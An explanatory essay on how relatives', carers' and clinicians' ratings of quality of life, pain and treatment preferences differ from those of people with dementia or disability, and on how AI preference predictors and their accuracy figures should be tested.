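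Part of the dispute over sucrose could be tested in adults. Researchers could give volunteers brief painful stimuli along with something that makes pain less unpleasant but no less intense, ask them to rate both intensity and unpleasantness, and see which rating the EEG response changes with. If it changed only with intensity, an unchanged response in a newborn given sucrose would be weak evidence that the needle bothered the baby as much as it would have without sucrose.

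## How judgements by family, carers and clinicians differ from the person's own

Few care homes can record brain activity, so when a resident cannot say how she is, staff usually ask a proxy, such as her daughter, a care assistant or a doctor. The FDA discourages proxy reports in drug trials, but in everyday care they may be the only evidence available. To find out how much proxies' answers differ from the person's own, researchers compare the two in people who can still answer for themselves.

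### Bias and noise

A simple model separates the ways a proxy can go wrong:

proxy rating = bias + slope × the person's own rating + noise.

Bias is a fixed number of points that proxies add or subtract. The slope is how much a proxy's rating changes when the person's own rating changes by one point. Noise is the remaining variation, which averages to zero.

Suppose residents rate their quality of life from 0 to 100, the slope is 1, the bias is −8 and the noise has a standard deviation of 15. Proxies would give a resident who rates her life at 70 an average of 62, though one daughter might say 45 and another 80. If the manager averages the ratings of 100 proxies, the random error falls to 15 ÷ √100, or 1.5 points, and with 10,000 proxies it falls to 0.15, but in both cases the average is still about 8 points too low.

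A slope below 1 is harder to notice. If the slope is 0.5 and the bias is +30, proxies give a resident who rates her life at 80 a rating of 70, one at 60 a rating of 60, and one at 40 a rating of 50. In a home where residents average 60, the average gap is zero, even though proxies underrate the more contented residents and overrate the less contented ones. Proxies also understate change, so a music programme that raised residents' own ratings by 10 points would raise the proxies' ratings by only 5. A constant bias is less of a problem for measuring change, because it cancels out when the same proxies rate the same people before and after.

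### Ratings of quality of life in dementia

Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives in explaining the difference*, pooled 96 studies in which people with dementia and their proxies completed the same quality-of-life questionnaire. With few exceptions, the proxies, who were mostly relatives, gave lower ratings than the people themselves. On the most common questionnaire, the QOL-AD, which runs from 13 to 52, people with dementia averaged 34.7 and proxies giving their own opinion averaged 30.4. On another, DEMQOL, the proxies' ratings were about 2 points higher.

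To combine questionnaires with different scales, Engel and colleagues divided each gap by the spread of the ratings. Proxies giving their own opinion rated 0.53 standard deviations lower than the person did (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.61). That is about 8 points on a 100-point scale if the ratings have a standard deviation of 15. The interval may be too narrow, because 299 of the 501 results behind it are scores for parts of the QOL-AD from 17 studies, and scores from the same people are not independent.

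The noise is also large, with a pooled intraclass correlation of only 0.30 across the six studies that reported one. Arons, Krabbe and colleagues (2013), in *Quality of life in dementia*, interviewed 175 people with mostly mild dementia separately from their carers. The patients rated their health at 72.8 out of 100 on average and the carers rated it at 65.3, but the intraclass correlation at the first interview was just 0.18. Adding 7.5 points to every carer's rating would correct the average but leave most individual ratings far from the patient's own.

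The gap widens as dementia gets worse. Engel and colleagues found a gap of 0.39 standard deviations in mild dementia, 0.74 in moderate and 1.28 in severe, although the last figure comes from only four results. In *Generic quality of life assessment in dementia patients*, proxies' ratings fell with severity, while people's own ratings showed no significant change. *Disease severity accounts for minimal variance of quality of life* also found no link between severity and lower self-ratings. But severity explained only a little of the variation in proxies' ratings, and on one questionnaire those ratings rose with severity after adjustment for other factors. Where the gap does widen, relatives may be upset by losses that no longer trouble the person, or people with more advanced dementia may be less aware of their difficulties and give answers that no longer reflect how they are.

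Carers' own lives also affect their ratings. Engel and colleagues couldn't test this because too few of the 96 studies described the carers, but *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer’s Disease (QoL-AD)* did test it. Relative to the person's own rating, the carer's was about 1 point lower for every 10 extra points on a scale of general burden, but about 1.4 points higher for every 10 extra points of distress about the person's behaviour. A tester therefore can't assume that a stressed carer will rate the person's quality of life too low.

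Arons and colleagues suspected that carers project their own quality of life onto the patient. Carers who rated their own health higher also rated the patient's higher, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.43 over three interviews. Arons and colleagues suggest that researchers could measure the carer's quality of life and correct for it. However, their model did not include the patient's own rating, and part of the link may be genuine. If a man with dementia wakes six times a night, he and his wife will both be worse off, and correcting for her quality of life would remove real information about his.

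These differences can affect which treatments patients get. NICE, which advises the health service in England on what to fund, repeatedly rejected the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab in 2024. *Self-reported quality of life in progressive cognitive decline* (2025) quotes NICE's concern that proxy ratings may have underestimated patients' quality of life, and argues that such ratings are helping to keep new drugs from patients. Low ratings do reduce the value of any extra time alive. But a drug that slows dementia mainly gives people longer in the milder stages, so its value depends on how much better those stages are than the later ones. If proxies see a bigger difference between the stages than patients do, as the widening gap suggests, their ratings could also make such a drug look better than patients' own ratings would.

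### Asking "how would she rate it?"

A daughter filling in a questionnaire can give her own rating of her mother's quality of life or estimate the rating her mother would give. If her mother used to read all day and no longer can, the daughter might rate her life 40 out of 100, but be sure that her mother, who never complained, would say 70. If the only instruction is "rate her quality of life", the daughter could honestly give either answer.

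In the 96 studies, the average gap was 0.25 standard deviations when proxies predicted the person's answer, about half as large as when they gave their own opinion. The choice of questionnaire could explain part of this difference, because more than half of the predicted results came from versions of DEMQOL and none of the own-opinion results did. On the QOL-AD, the pooled gap was about the same for both kinds of answer, at 4.3 and 4.2 points.

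Two of the studies are more convincing because they included both questions. Bosboom and colleagues (2012) used the QOL-AD, and Leontjevas and colleagues (2016) used the EQ-5D, a general health questionnaire on which 1 is full health.

| Study | Person's own rating | "How would she rate it?" | "How do you rate it?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosboom and colleagues | 34.7 | 32.1 | 29.5 |
| Leontjevas and colleagues | 0.609 | 0.555 | 0.492 |

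In both, asking for a prediction removed at least half of the gap. However, *Gender-dependence of substituted judgment on quality of life in patients with dementia* found that predicted answers still depended on the proxy's own characteristics, and differently for men and women. It concluded that these predictions cannot replace the patient's own answers.

The prediction question suits a tester who wants the person's view, but an accurate prediction can still miss pain, a weakness the averages do not reveal. A stoical woman would say "I'm fine" even when her hip hurts, so a perfect prediction would be "I'm fine" too. In advanced dementia, it is also unclear which answer the daughter should predict. Her mother might have called this life unbearable at 60 but might call it pleasant now, which raises the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser again. The form should specify whether the daughter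 is to predict her mother's earlier view or her present one.

### Ratings of pain

Proxies can overestimate pain as well as underestimate it. *Challenge of assessing symptoms in seriously ill intensive care unit patients* (Puntillo, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2012) compared American patients' ratings of ten symptoms with those of a relative, a nurse and a doctor. Only 89 of the 245 patients could answer on the day. Relatives agreed with patients best, with intraclass correlations of 0.35 to 0.48 for six symptoms, including pain. The correlation was 0.40 for doctors' ratings of pain and no higher than 0.32 for nurses' ratings of any symptom. All three groups tended to rate pain higher than the patients did, though by less than one point on a scale from 0 to 3. The interviews took place hours apart, so some of the disagreement may reflect real changes in the pain.

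Most comparisons find that professionals underestimate pain, especially when it is severe. In *Comparison of different pain scoring systems in critically ill patients*, 33% of patients who could report their pain scored it at 4 or more out of 10, but only 18% of nurses' scores for them were that high. *Health care providers underestimate symptom intensities of cancer patients* found the same tendency across several European centres. For nursing-home residents with dementia, *The process of pain assessment in people with dementia* found only three studies that compared staff assessments with residents' own, and their results conflict.

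A slope below 1 could explain some of this conflict. Nurses whose ratings stay near the middle of the scale will overrate mild pain and underrate severe pain, so a study's result depends on how much pain its patients are in. Part of the pattern is a statistical artefact. Patients' own ratings contain noise, and some of the highest come from patients who rated their pain unusually high that day. Anyone else's ratings of those patients would tend to be lower. A study should therefore report the gap across the whole range of pain and allow for noise in the patients' ratings.

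### Quality of life with a disability

Doctors often have to judge whether a treatment would give someone a life worth having. *Physicians’ Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 714 US doctors, 82.4% of whom said that people with a significant disability have "a little worse" or "a lot worse" quality of life than people without one. The response rate was 61%, which is good for a survey of doctors.

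This does not prove that the doctors were wrong, because the question lumped all disabilities together and Iezzoni and colleagues did not ask disabled people to rate their own lives. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites evidence that becoming disabled can lower well-being, for some people in the long term, so "a little worse" could fairly describe the average. The danger is that a doctor will apply the average to a patient whose own view is quite different.

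Many disabled people rate their lives highly. Albrecht and Devlieger called this the disability paradox in 1999, after interviewing 153 people. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* reports that 54.3% of the interviewees with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent.

Locked-in syndrome, which usually follows a stroke in the brainstem, leaves the mind intact but the person unable to speak or move, except perhaps to blink or look up and down. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association. They asked each person to rate their life from −5, for the worst period they had ever had, to +5, for the best period before the illness. They analysed the answers of 65 people and classed the 47 (72%) who gave a score of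 0 or more as happy. The median score was +3 in that group and −4 among the other 18.

People who were happy on this scale did not always want to live as long as possible, since only half of them wanted resuscitation if their heart stopped. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, reviewed 13 studies and found that patients' well-being was mostly reasonable and that carers and professionals seemed to underrate it. But between 27% and 68% of patients, depending on the study, had thought about suicide or euthanasia.

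### Why the ratings differ

Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be true of the same person.

| Explanation | How it produces the gap | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy error | The proxy thinks about what the person has lost and overlooks her ordinary good hours | Proxies raise their ratings after recording how she spends a few days |
| Adaptation | She has come to feel better, and others still judge by the early months | Her mood recovers over time, along with her rating |
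| Different standards | She compares herself with other residents, and her daughter compares her with how she used to be | The gap shrinks when both use the same comparison |
| Selective response | The people who feel worst do not answer | Ratings fall when researchers reach those people |

Selective response could have strongly biased the locked-in survey. The share of invited people who were happy could be anywhere from 28%, if all 103 people missing from the analysis were unhappy, to 89%, if they were all happy. People who replied but skipped the quality-of-life questions had more pain than those who answered them, which suggests that the survey's figure of 72% happy is too high. But selective response cannot explain the gap between proxy ratings and people's own in the dementia studies, because each proxy rated a person who had also answered.

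Some evidence suggests that people adapt to being locked in. Those who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy, but Bruno and colleagues point out that unhappy patients may die sooner, which would produce the same pattern. Following the same people over time avoids part of that problem. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes 39 locked-in patients who answered in both 2007 and 2013, and nearly 75% of them reported a stable or better quality of life. But the study missed the early years, since participants had been ill for an average of eight years by 2007, and only 39 of the 67 people who took part that year answered again in 2013.

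Engel and colleagues cite interviews in which people with dementia compared themselves with their peers, while carers compared them with their past selves. The locked-in survey tied both ends of its scale to the person's own life to prevent such a difference in standards. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the paralysing disease ALS who live with a feeding tube, argues instead that people asked about their quality of life name the good things they still experience and treat their handicap as a fact of life. On that account, a man who rates his life highly is neither mistaken nor adding up gains and losses, so his rating would be a poor measure of how much he has lost to the disease.

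A proxy can influence even a self-report. The locked-in patients needed a helper to complete the form, and some may have wanted to spare the helper's feelings, although the instructions told helpers not to influence the answers. The 8 points of "bias" in the model are therefore the gap between the proxies' ratings and the person's own, which is the same as the proxies' distance from the truth only if proxy error explains the whole gap.

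### Training an AI on proxies' ratings

A developer who wants an AI to estimate quality of life from care notes needs thousands of labelled examples. Relatives' ratings are easy to collect, so the developer may train the AI on some of them and test it on the rest. The model at the start of this section shows how this can go wrong. We again assume that relatives rate residents 8 points lower than residents rate themselves, with noise of 15, and we treat the residents' own ratings as correct.

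An AI that estimated every resident's own rating perfectly would seem to be off by √(8² + 15²), or 17 points, when the developer checked it against the relatives' ratings. If it learned to subtract 8 points from every estimate, its measured error would fall to 15. It could reduce that error further by learning about the relatives. Suppose their moods account for part of the noise, with a standard deviation of 9, and affect what they tell staff, which staff then record in the notes. An AI that learned to use this information could lower its measured error to 12 points, because 15² = 9² + 12².

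| What the AI estimates | Typical error against relatives' ratings | Typical error against residents' own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The resident's own rating | 17 | 0 |
| The same, less 8 points | 15 | 8 |
| The same, less 8 points, adjusted for the relative's mood | 12 | 12 |

The developer would choose the last version, which is the worst for the residents. The test ratings have the same bias as the training ratings, so the developer could not see the problem from the test results.

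*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) shows that a model trained on mismeasured labels learns the errors along with the truth, and that a larger sample does not reduce the resulting bias unless the errors happen to cancel out. Errors concentrated in one group can be especially damaging. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed positive labels to negative in one group of a criminal-justice dataset. One model's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, fell from 0.67 with no labels changed to 0.58 with 80% changed and 0.55 with all changed. If relatives regularly missed pain in residents with stiff faces, their reports would introduce similar errors into a pain dataset.

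Two findings from other fields suggest what a developer could do. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) studies models that predict rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending, and derives conditions under which leaving out some inputs improves predictions of reoffending itself. The developer of the care-notes AI could start by removing inputs that mainly describe the relative, such as the relative's comments about their own week. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021) used many biased labels and a few good ones to train models to spot abusive comments, and the most accurate approach was to finish training on the good labels. The developer could likewise finish training on ratings from residents who can answer, and should keep some of those ratings back for the test.

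### Correcting for the bias

That remedy is a form of calibration. A tester measures the bias and slope of proxies' ratings of people who can report, then uses them to correct other proxies' ratings. In the worked example, the correction is to add 8 points. Calibration depends on the same assumption as the tests of pain scales on conscious patients, that the error is the same in people who cannot report, and the dementia studies give reason to doubt it. With a standard deviation of 15, the gaps that Engel and colleagues found are about 6 points in mild dementia and 19 in severe dementia. A correction based on people with mild dementia would therefore leave 13 points of the gap in severe dementia. But if people with severe dementia overrate their lives because they are unaware of their problems, adding 19 points would be too much.

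Calibrating each proxy individually makes their ratings somewhat less of a guess. *Self-reported quality of life in progressive cognitive decline* proposes "calibration windows", periods when the person can still answer and a carer learns to interpret her. For example, a mother and daughter could separately rate the mother's quality of life once a month for a year. If the gap between their ratings had a standard deviation of 15 points, 12 pairs would give an estimate of the average gap with a standard error of about 4.3 points (15 ÷ √12). The proposal is untested, and the daughter's bias may change as her mother declines.

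Asking several kinds of proxy helps if their biases differ, but often they don't. *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia* (Robertson, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) pooled ratings and found a difference of only 0.06 standard deviations between staff and relatives, which could easily be zero. If both groups rate residents 8 points too low, their agreement will be falsely reassuring. Averages can also match while judgements of individual patients differ. *Symptom assessment in the dying* (Martinsson, Brännström and Andersson, 2023) compared relatives' and professionals' reports on 1,131 Swedish patients in their last week of life and found a kappa of 0.25 for whether the patient had been in pain. Such a disagreement is a reason to look more closely at the patient, but it does not show who was right.

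Another remedy is to ask only about things a proxy can see. Engel and colleagues cite better agreement on mobility than on emotional well-being. Still, observers can judge the same visible sign differently. *Preliminary clinical testing to inform development* tested a version of the CPOT, the intensive-care pain checklist, for relatives. Relatives and nurses agreed moderately about vocal sounds or tolerance of the ventilator, slightly about body movements, and poorly about facial expression and muscle tension. A tester who uses such items should train the relatives with video examples and check their agreement again.

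Testers should report results separately for each type of rater, whatever corrections they make. *HERO* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI models, explains that a change in the mix of annotators between two rounds can look like a change in quality. The same can happen in a care home. Suppose relatives give residents an average of 55 and staff give the same residents 65. If staff complete 20% of the forms one year and 60% the next, the home's average rises from 57 to 61 although no resident's life has changed. Pain findings also depend on the source. Resnick, McPherson and colleagues (2026), in *Pain Assessment in Nursing Home Residents Living with Dementia*, found evidence of pain in 13% of 156 residents by verbal report and in 27% by observation.

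### What proxies know

Relatives should still be consulted despite these problems. *Family members’ perceptions of pain behaviors and pain management of adult patients* cites a study of 2,645 patients and relatives in which the relatives correctly judged whether the patient was in pain 73.5% of the time. They overestimated pain in 16.8% of cases and underestimated it in 9.7%. Overestimating is the safer error when deciding whether to look for a cause of pain. Nursing organisations in the US and Canada recommend consulting relatives because they may recognise subtle signs that clinicians miss.

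Staff can also miss pain in people who are able to report it. In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49% of 51 patients said they had pain, and most of those had not told the clinical staff. Someone who spends hours with the patient every day has more chances to find out about the pain. Quality-of-life research that left out proxies would also have to leave out residents with the most severe dementia.

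A relative's knowledge is most useful when it is specific enough to test. The daughter of the woman in the chair might say that her mother twists her wedding ring when something hurts. Staff could film the mother on several mornings while she stands up, which may hurt her hip, and while someone brushes her hair, which should not hurt. Someone who hasn't heard the daughter's theory could then watch only the mother's hands and count the twists. If she twists the ring almost every time she stands and hardly ever during the brushing, staff should add it to her pain checklist, since neither PAINAD nor PainChek has an item for it. They could then check whether she does it less after paracetamol.

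## Checking an inferred preference: offered choices, surrogates and AI predictors

Counting how often a woman twists her ring may show that she is in pain, but not how she would like to spend the afternoon. The simplest way to check a guess about what someone wants is to offer them two things and see which they take.

### Two objects on a table

Psychologists developed this method, called a preference assessment, for people with little or no speech. In the earliest versions, as *Assessing Preferences for Animals in Children with Autism* describes, a researcher showed the person one item at a time and recorded which ones they approached. Having the person choose between items later proved better at predicting which would work as rewards.

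In *Preference for leisure items over edible items in individuals with dementia*, Lucock, Sharp and Jones (2020) offered paired choices to seven people in two care homes. All seven could speak, but their answers were not always relevant. Anne, for example, replied "oh yes, that's great isn't it?" when the researchers asked her what she liked to do.

The researchers talked to each resident, or to relatives or staff, and picked four foods and four leisure items, such as a jigsaw or family photos. The resident tried each one first. A researcher then put two of them on a table, named them and asked which the resident would prefer. Touching, pointing at, grabbing or naming an item counted as a choice, and the resident then got a portion of the food or a minute with the activity. If the resident didn't choose within five seconds, the researcher asked again, and after five more seconds without a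 choice went on to the next pair.

Eight items make 28 pairs. Each pair appeared twice with the sides swapped, which made 56 trials, spread over several sessions. Swapping the sides lets the tester see when a resident is choosing by habit rather than preference, because someone who always takes the item on the left will choose every item in exactly half of its trials. In this study, six of the seven residents chose their favourite in at least 80% of its trials, and for all six it was a leisure item.

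Since a choice can be a touch or a grab, a care assistant could try this with the woman in the chair. The assistant would have to decide beforehand what counts as a choice, perhaps a reach or a three-second look, and a second observer should record the choices independently.

### Whether the choice predicts anything

People can also choose out of politeness or confusion, so researchers check whether they later use what they chose. Lucock and colleagues gave each resident their highest-, middle- and lowest-ranked leisure items, three times each in random order, and timed how long they spent with each one over five minutes. Four of the six residents spent longest with their favourite, and chance alone would produce at least four about one time in ten. Maria, one of the other two residents, spent about 30 seconds less with her favourite than with either of the other items.

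The test was hard to pass because even the lowest-ranked item could be popular; Rosie had chosen hers in 65% of its trials. An earlier study, *Utility of the multiple‐stimulus without replacement procedure and stability of preferences*, followed seven people with dementia for three to five months. Lucock and colleagues report that five of them engaged more with their highest-ranked item than with their lowest, but a result at least this strong would occur by chance more than one time in five. They also describe a stricter test by Virués-Ortega and colleagues, who made a preferred item the reward for an action. All three people with dementia who took this test then performed the action more often.

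Mood gives another check on an inferred preference. In *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia*, Bigwood, Staples and Sharp (2026) counted smiles, frowns and signs of confusion as well as choices. Their four participants were 80 to 96 years old and could all speak in full sentences. The researchers fitted the method to each person instead of using pairs. Dorothy and Luka chose from six items on a table, each removed after its turn. Anna had seven items within reach for ten minutes. Nina saw one item at a time because she could not scan a row of objects.

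Politeness hid what Dorothy and Anna preferred. Dorothy asked how much the researchers were selling the items for. She chose a drawing pad and pens but had not used them by the next visit. The researchers then told her that everything was already paid for and that she would not offend anyone by disliking it. Before that, she had picked drawing third, fourth or fifth out of six. Afterwards she picked it only once, in last place. Anna mostly ignored the items and talked to the researcher. When the researcher chatted with her for ten minutes first and then pretended to have paperwork, she spent an average of 58% of the session with a book she had not touched before. Someone who had run only the standard version would have concluded that Anna did not care for books.

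All four participants smiled or laughed more often in the adapted sessions. This does not show that the adapted sessions identified better activities, because Anna and Nina also got extra conversation, which alone could have cheered them up. To test a preference against mood, a researcher should count smiles separately for the favourite and the least favourite item, with the same amount of company for both.

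Offering choices also showed that one of Dorothy's favourites was a puzzle, which neither she nor her carers, when asked, had named among the things she liked most.

### What cannot go on the table

The person has to try both options, so the method works only for things that are present and concrete. It can't be used for a feeding tube, for example, because nobody can try one for a minute and then exchange it for something else. It also gives only a ranking. Frank, in the study by Lucock and colleagues, passed over tea because he "could have tea any time", so his choices do not show that he would give up tea. Someone who dislikes both items may still take the less unpleasant one, so a tester should make it easy to refuse both.

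Some researchers are trying to extend the method to care. *Developing an Accessible Discrete Choice Survey to Identify Supportive Care Preferences* (2026) describes a survey designed so that older adults with dementia can choose between care options themselves. They have to imagine the options, though, which gets harder as dementia progresses. A tester can ask again later to see how consistent the answers are. Burshnic and Bourgeois (2020), in *Supporting Persons With Severe Dementia in Communicating Their Preferences*, did this with 21 residents with severe dementia, in two assessments a week apart. But a consistent answer is evidence of what the person wants now, which may differ from what she wanted before she became ill.

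### Asking relatives to guess

For decisions such as whether to use a feeding tube, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a spouse or child. In many countries the surrogate is supposed to use substituted judgement, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a question of fact (what would the patient have decided?) and a moral claim (that the surrogate should decide the same), and a tester can check only the factual part.

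Even that is impossible to check directly. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues point out in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that the patient cannot confirm the answer, may have left no record, and may die. If she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants.

Researchers therefore test surrogates on people who can still answer. They might ask a healthy 70-year-old whether he would want a ventilator if he had severe dementia and caught pneumonia. His wife, in another room, predicts his answer, and the researchers count how often such predictions match the answers. Like the tests of pain scales on conscious patients, this method assumes that the results also apply to people who have lost capacity. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people who are close to losing capacity, by comparing predictions with what these people say shortly before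 they lose it and, if they recover, afterwards.

In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler pooled 16 studies of this kind and found that surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates who had already discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate. Later papers describe this evidence differently. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that accuracy rarely exceeds 68%, but 68% is an average, so some results must have been higher. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* calls surrogates no more reliable than chance.

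Surrogates' own views probably cause some of the errors. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports on a study in which surrogates' values and their assumptions about life with dementia seemed to influence whether they recommended life-sustaining treatment.

### Scoring 80% without knowing anything

Whether 68% is good depends on how the patients' answers were split. Suppose 100 people consider a feeding tube in advanced dementia, and 80 would refuse it. The table compares three ways of predicting their answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for those who would refuse the tube and those who would not.

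| Predictor | Right about the 80 who refuse | Right about the 20 who accept | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts refusal | 80 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| Predicts refusal for a random 80% of people | 64 | 4 | 68% | 50% |
| Relatives with some real knowledge | 60 | 12 | 72% | 67.5% |

The rule in the top row uses no information about individuals and gives the same answer for everyone. It scores 80% but is wrong about all 20 people who want the tube. The relatives in the bottom row correctly identify 12 of those 20, yet their accuracy is 8 points lower. A developer who chose on accuracy alone would replace the relatives with the rule.

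The accuracy of random guessing in the middle row happens to match the 68% from the 2006 review. This does not show that real surrogates guess at random, because the questions in those studies did not all split 80 to 20. But it explains how one writer can treat 68% as an achievement while another calls surrogates no better than chance. Without the patients' answers to each question, nobody can tell from a pooled accuracy how much the surrogates knew.

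The answers used to check predictions also have weaknesses. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. If 30% of people reversed a yes-or-no answer before the decision arose, a predictor that perfectly reproduced everyone's first answers would match only 70% of their later wishes.

Some answers also rest on false beliefs. When researchers asked older adults in Switzerland how likely a 70-year-old is to survive cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) outside hospital, only about 9% answered correctly. Those who did were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR for themselves. A predictor trained on such answers may reproduce preferences based on misinformation.

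### Predicting from the group or from the person

Preference predictors are meant to do better than relatives, or at least to help them. Annette Rid and David Wendler set out the best-known version in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the surveys they had in mind, in which a large number of people would give their age, sex, education, religion, general values and relevant experiences, and say what treatment they would want in various hypothetical cases. A statistical model would link those characteristics to their treatment choices. When a patient lost capacity, her doctors could enter her characteristics and get the probability that she would want a given treatment.

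Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They describe S, a married woman of 26 who is in a vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She made no advance directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A population-based predictor might show that most young women with her background would refuse it.

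The personalised predictor would be a large language model trained further on text by or about S, such as her emails, blog posts, medical records and earlier treatment decisions. It might predict that S, unlike most women her age, would want the feeding to continue. It would also predict how sure she would be and how much say she would want her family to have. By 2026 the researchers were still working on a prototype and had not formally tested one.

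### The tests of 2025 and 2026

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Georg Starke and colleagues, comes closest to a clinical test. The researchers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want CPR if their heart stopped. One model used demographic facts, a second added the kind of information found in health records, and a third added personal values and preferences. Each model was tested on people left out of its training data. The best was right 70.6% of the time, and all three were more accurate than the participants' partners.

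*When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a Code & Cure podcast episode about the study, adds that about 800 partners took part and were right about 58% of the time. Many answered "I don't know", and the comparison depends on how the researchers counted those answers. If 15% of partners had said "I don't know" and the researchers had counted them all as wrong, the partners who gave an answer would have been right about 68% of the time.

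About 65% of older adults in Switzerland say they would want CPR. If the 1,811 participants were typical, a rule that always predicted "yes" would have been right about 65% of the time, well ahead of the partners and only five or six points behind the best model. Code & Cure reports the demographic model's accuracy as "above 60%", which could be above or below 65%. So the study gives good evidence that partners predict badly, but much weaker evidence that the models can identify what an individual wants.

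Tests of language models have the same gap. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4 a sample of patients' choices between treatments and asked it to predict other choices. It was right 70.5% of the time in one experiment and 69.9% in another. In a third, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. If each question had two options, 53% is barely better than chance. Cheng describes GPT-4's accuracy as comparable to that of surrogates, but surrogates in other studies answered different questions, which may have been easier or harder.

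In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 could predict an individual's choice from their other choices. Each of 605 simulated patients made six choices between two donor kidneys, which differed in how long they would work well, how long they would work poorly, and how long the patient would have to wait. GPT-4 predicted one of the six choices correctly 75.5% of the time after seeing one of the patient's other choices, and 80.0% of the time after seeing all five.

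That gain of 4.5 points suggests that the model learned something about individuals. But the researchers simulated the patients using a statistical model fitted to real people's answers, so the patients may have chosen more consistently than real people would. The researchers report that GPT-4's average confidence was close to its accuracy, about 79 out of 100 when it had seen five choices, but this does not show that GPT-4 was less confident in the cases it got wrong.

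*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could predict real people's moral choices about who should receive a kidney, and the results were less favourable. The models improved little or not at all after seeing 20 of a person's earlier decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions predicted the person's other choices with 82% accuracy when people had to choose, and 76% when they could also be undecided. The decisions therefore contained enough information, but the language models failed to use it. GPT-4 is more than three years old and newer models may do better, but a developer should still try fitting a small network first.

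Outside medicine, researchers have built "digital twins", language models instructed to answer as a particular person would. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) used data from more than 2,000 people who had each answered over 500 questions. The twins matched 71.7% of people's answers, which was 87.7% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers when asked the same questions again. These figures imply that people repeated about 82% of their answers.

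The second number sounds much better than the first, but neither shows how well random answers would score. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which used the same dataset, random answers scored 62.9%. If they did as well in the earlier test, they would have reached 77% of people's own consistency. The paper also found that using a person's full data did not make the twins significantly more accurate than using demographic facts alone, although it did improve the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's.

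The two kinds of number have been confused in the debate over personalised predictors. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which language models used interviews to predict people's attitudes with about 85% accuracy. That figure is also a ratio. The models reproduced people's answers 85% as well as the people themselves did two weeks later, so the share of correct predictions was lower.

### Which comparisons to demand

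Anyone judging a predictor should ask for several comparisons, all on the same people and the same questions.

| Compare the predictor with | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer to each question | Whether it knows more than what most people want |
| A model that uses only age, sex and similar facts | Whether the personal data add anything |
| The same predictor, given the writing of someone else of the same age and sex | Whether it uses this person's data at all |
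| The person's actual surrogate, with and without the prediction | Whether it would improve on what happens now |
| The person's own answers some weeks later | How much accuracy is possible |

The developer should publish the predictor's accuracy separately for people who want the treatment and people who refuse it. A predictor for S should also be accurate for people who disagree with most others of their age and background, because they are the people for whom a personal prediction matters.

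Predictors that give probabilities also need to be tested for calibration. Among patients given a 70% chance of wanting CPR, about 70% should want it. But calibration is not enough, because a predictor could give all 100 people in the feeding-tube example a 20% chance of accepting and be perfectly calibrated. The probabilities must also be higher for the people who accept than for those who refuse.

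### Objections to the data

Personalised predictors need personal data, and much of what is available may be misleading, even medical records, which look like the safest source. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in patients' records agreed with their stated preferences only 30.2% of the time, so a model that predicted those orders perfectly would have been wrong about most patients' preferences.

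Records may also be more misleading for some groups than for others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* notes that records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. In the US, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of historical mistrust. A model trained on these orders could learn to predict patients' trust in doctors instead of their preferences about resuscitation. Developers should therefore test predictors against what people say they want, and report the results for each group.

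Emails and social media posts have other problems. A woman who writes that she would stop treatment for a friend's dying mother may want something different for herself. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that training a predictor on such text loses the date of a remark, who heard it and whether it was a joke. Earp and colleagues had proposed giving medically relevant text more weight in training. Marchegiani replies that people who already know which text matters can read it themselves.

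Marchegiani also cites the objection that written data leave out tone of voice, gestures and expressions, which convey much of what people want. A husband may remember that his wife laughed when she said she'd rather be dead than in a nursing home. This is a good reason to keep him involved, but it doesn't show that he predicts better than the predictor. The Swiss partners had presumably seen many such gestures, and they were right only 58% of the time. A tester could measure how much the husband's knowledge adds by comparing the predictor's answers with those of a husband who has seen its prediction.

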